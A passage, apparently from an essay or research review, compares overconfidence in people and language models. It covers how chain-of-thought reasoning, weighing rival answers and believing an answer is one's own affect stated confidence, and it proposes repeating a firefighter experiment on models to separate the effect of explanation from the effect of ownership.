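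A model writes its chain of thought before it answers, while in most experiments people explained an answer they had already chosen. The closest human equivalent is the first Oregon experiment, in which volunteers listed reasons for and against both options and then chose. Their overconfidence fell, which is closer to the results for models that consider alternatives in their reasoning than to Fu and colleagues' results.

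The comparison between people and models is stronger for stated confidence. Both give better confidence ratings when they have considered rival answers, and both rate an answer more highly if they believe, or the conversation implies, that it is theirs. The causes may differ, though. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on large amounts of text and become overconfident when developers train them to follow instructions. Other researchers they cite attribute this partly to scoring systems that favour confident replies during that training. A model's overconfidence might therefore have little to do with explaining.

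Models are better subjects than people in one respect, because a researcher can run a model on the same question with and without a chain of thought, and neither run affects the other. People remember questions they have answered, and they probably justify their answers silently even when nobody asks them to. A model that has to reply with a single letter can't write out its reasons first, although it may do some of the work internally. The firefighter experiment would therefore be easy to repeat on models. A researcher would pick one of the four options at random, have the model write an argument for it, present that argument as the user's, and ask the model how likely the option is to be right. Repeating this with the argument in the model's own part of the conversation would show how much of any rise in confidence comes from the explanation and how much from ownership.
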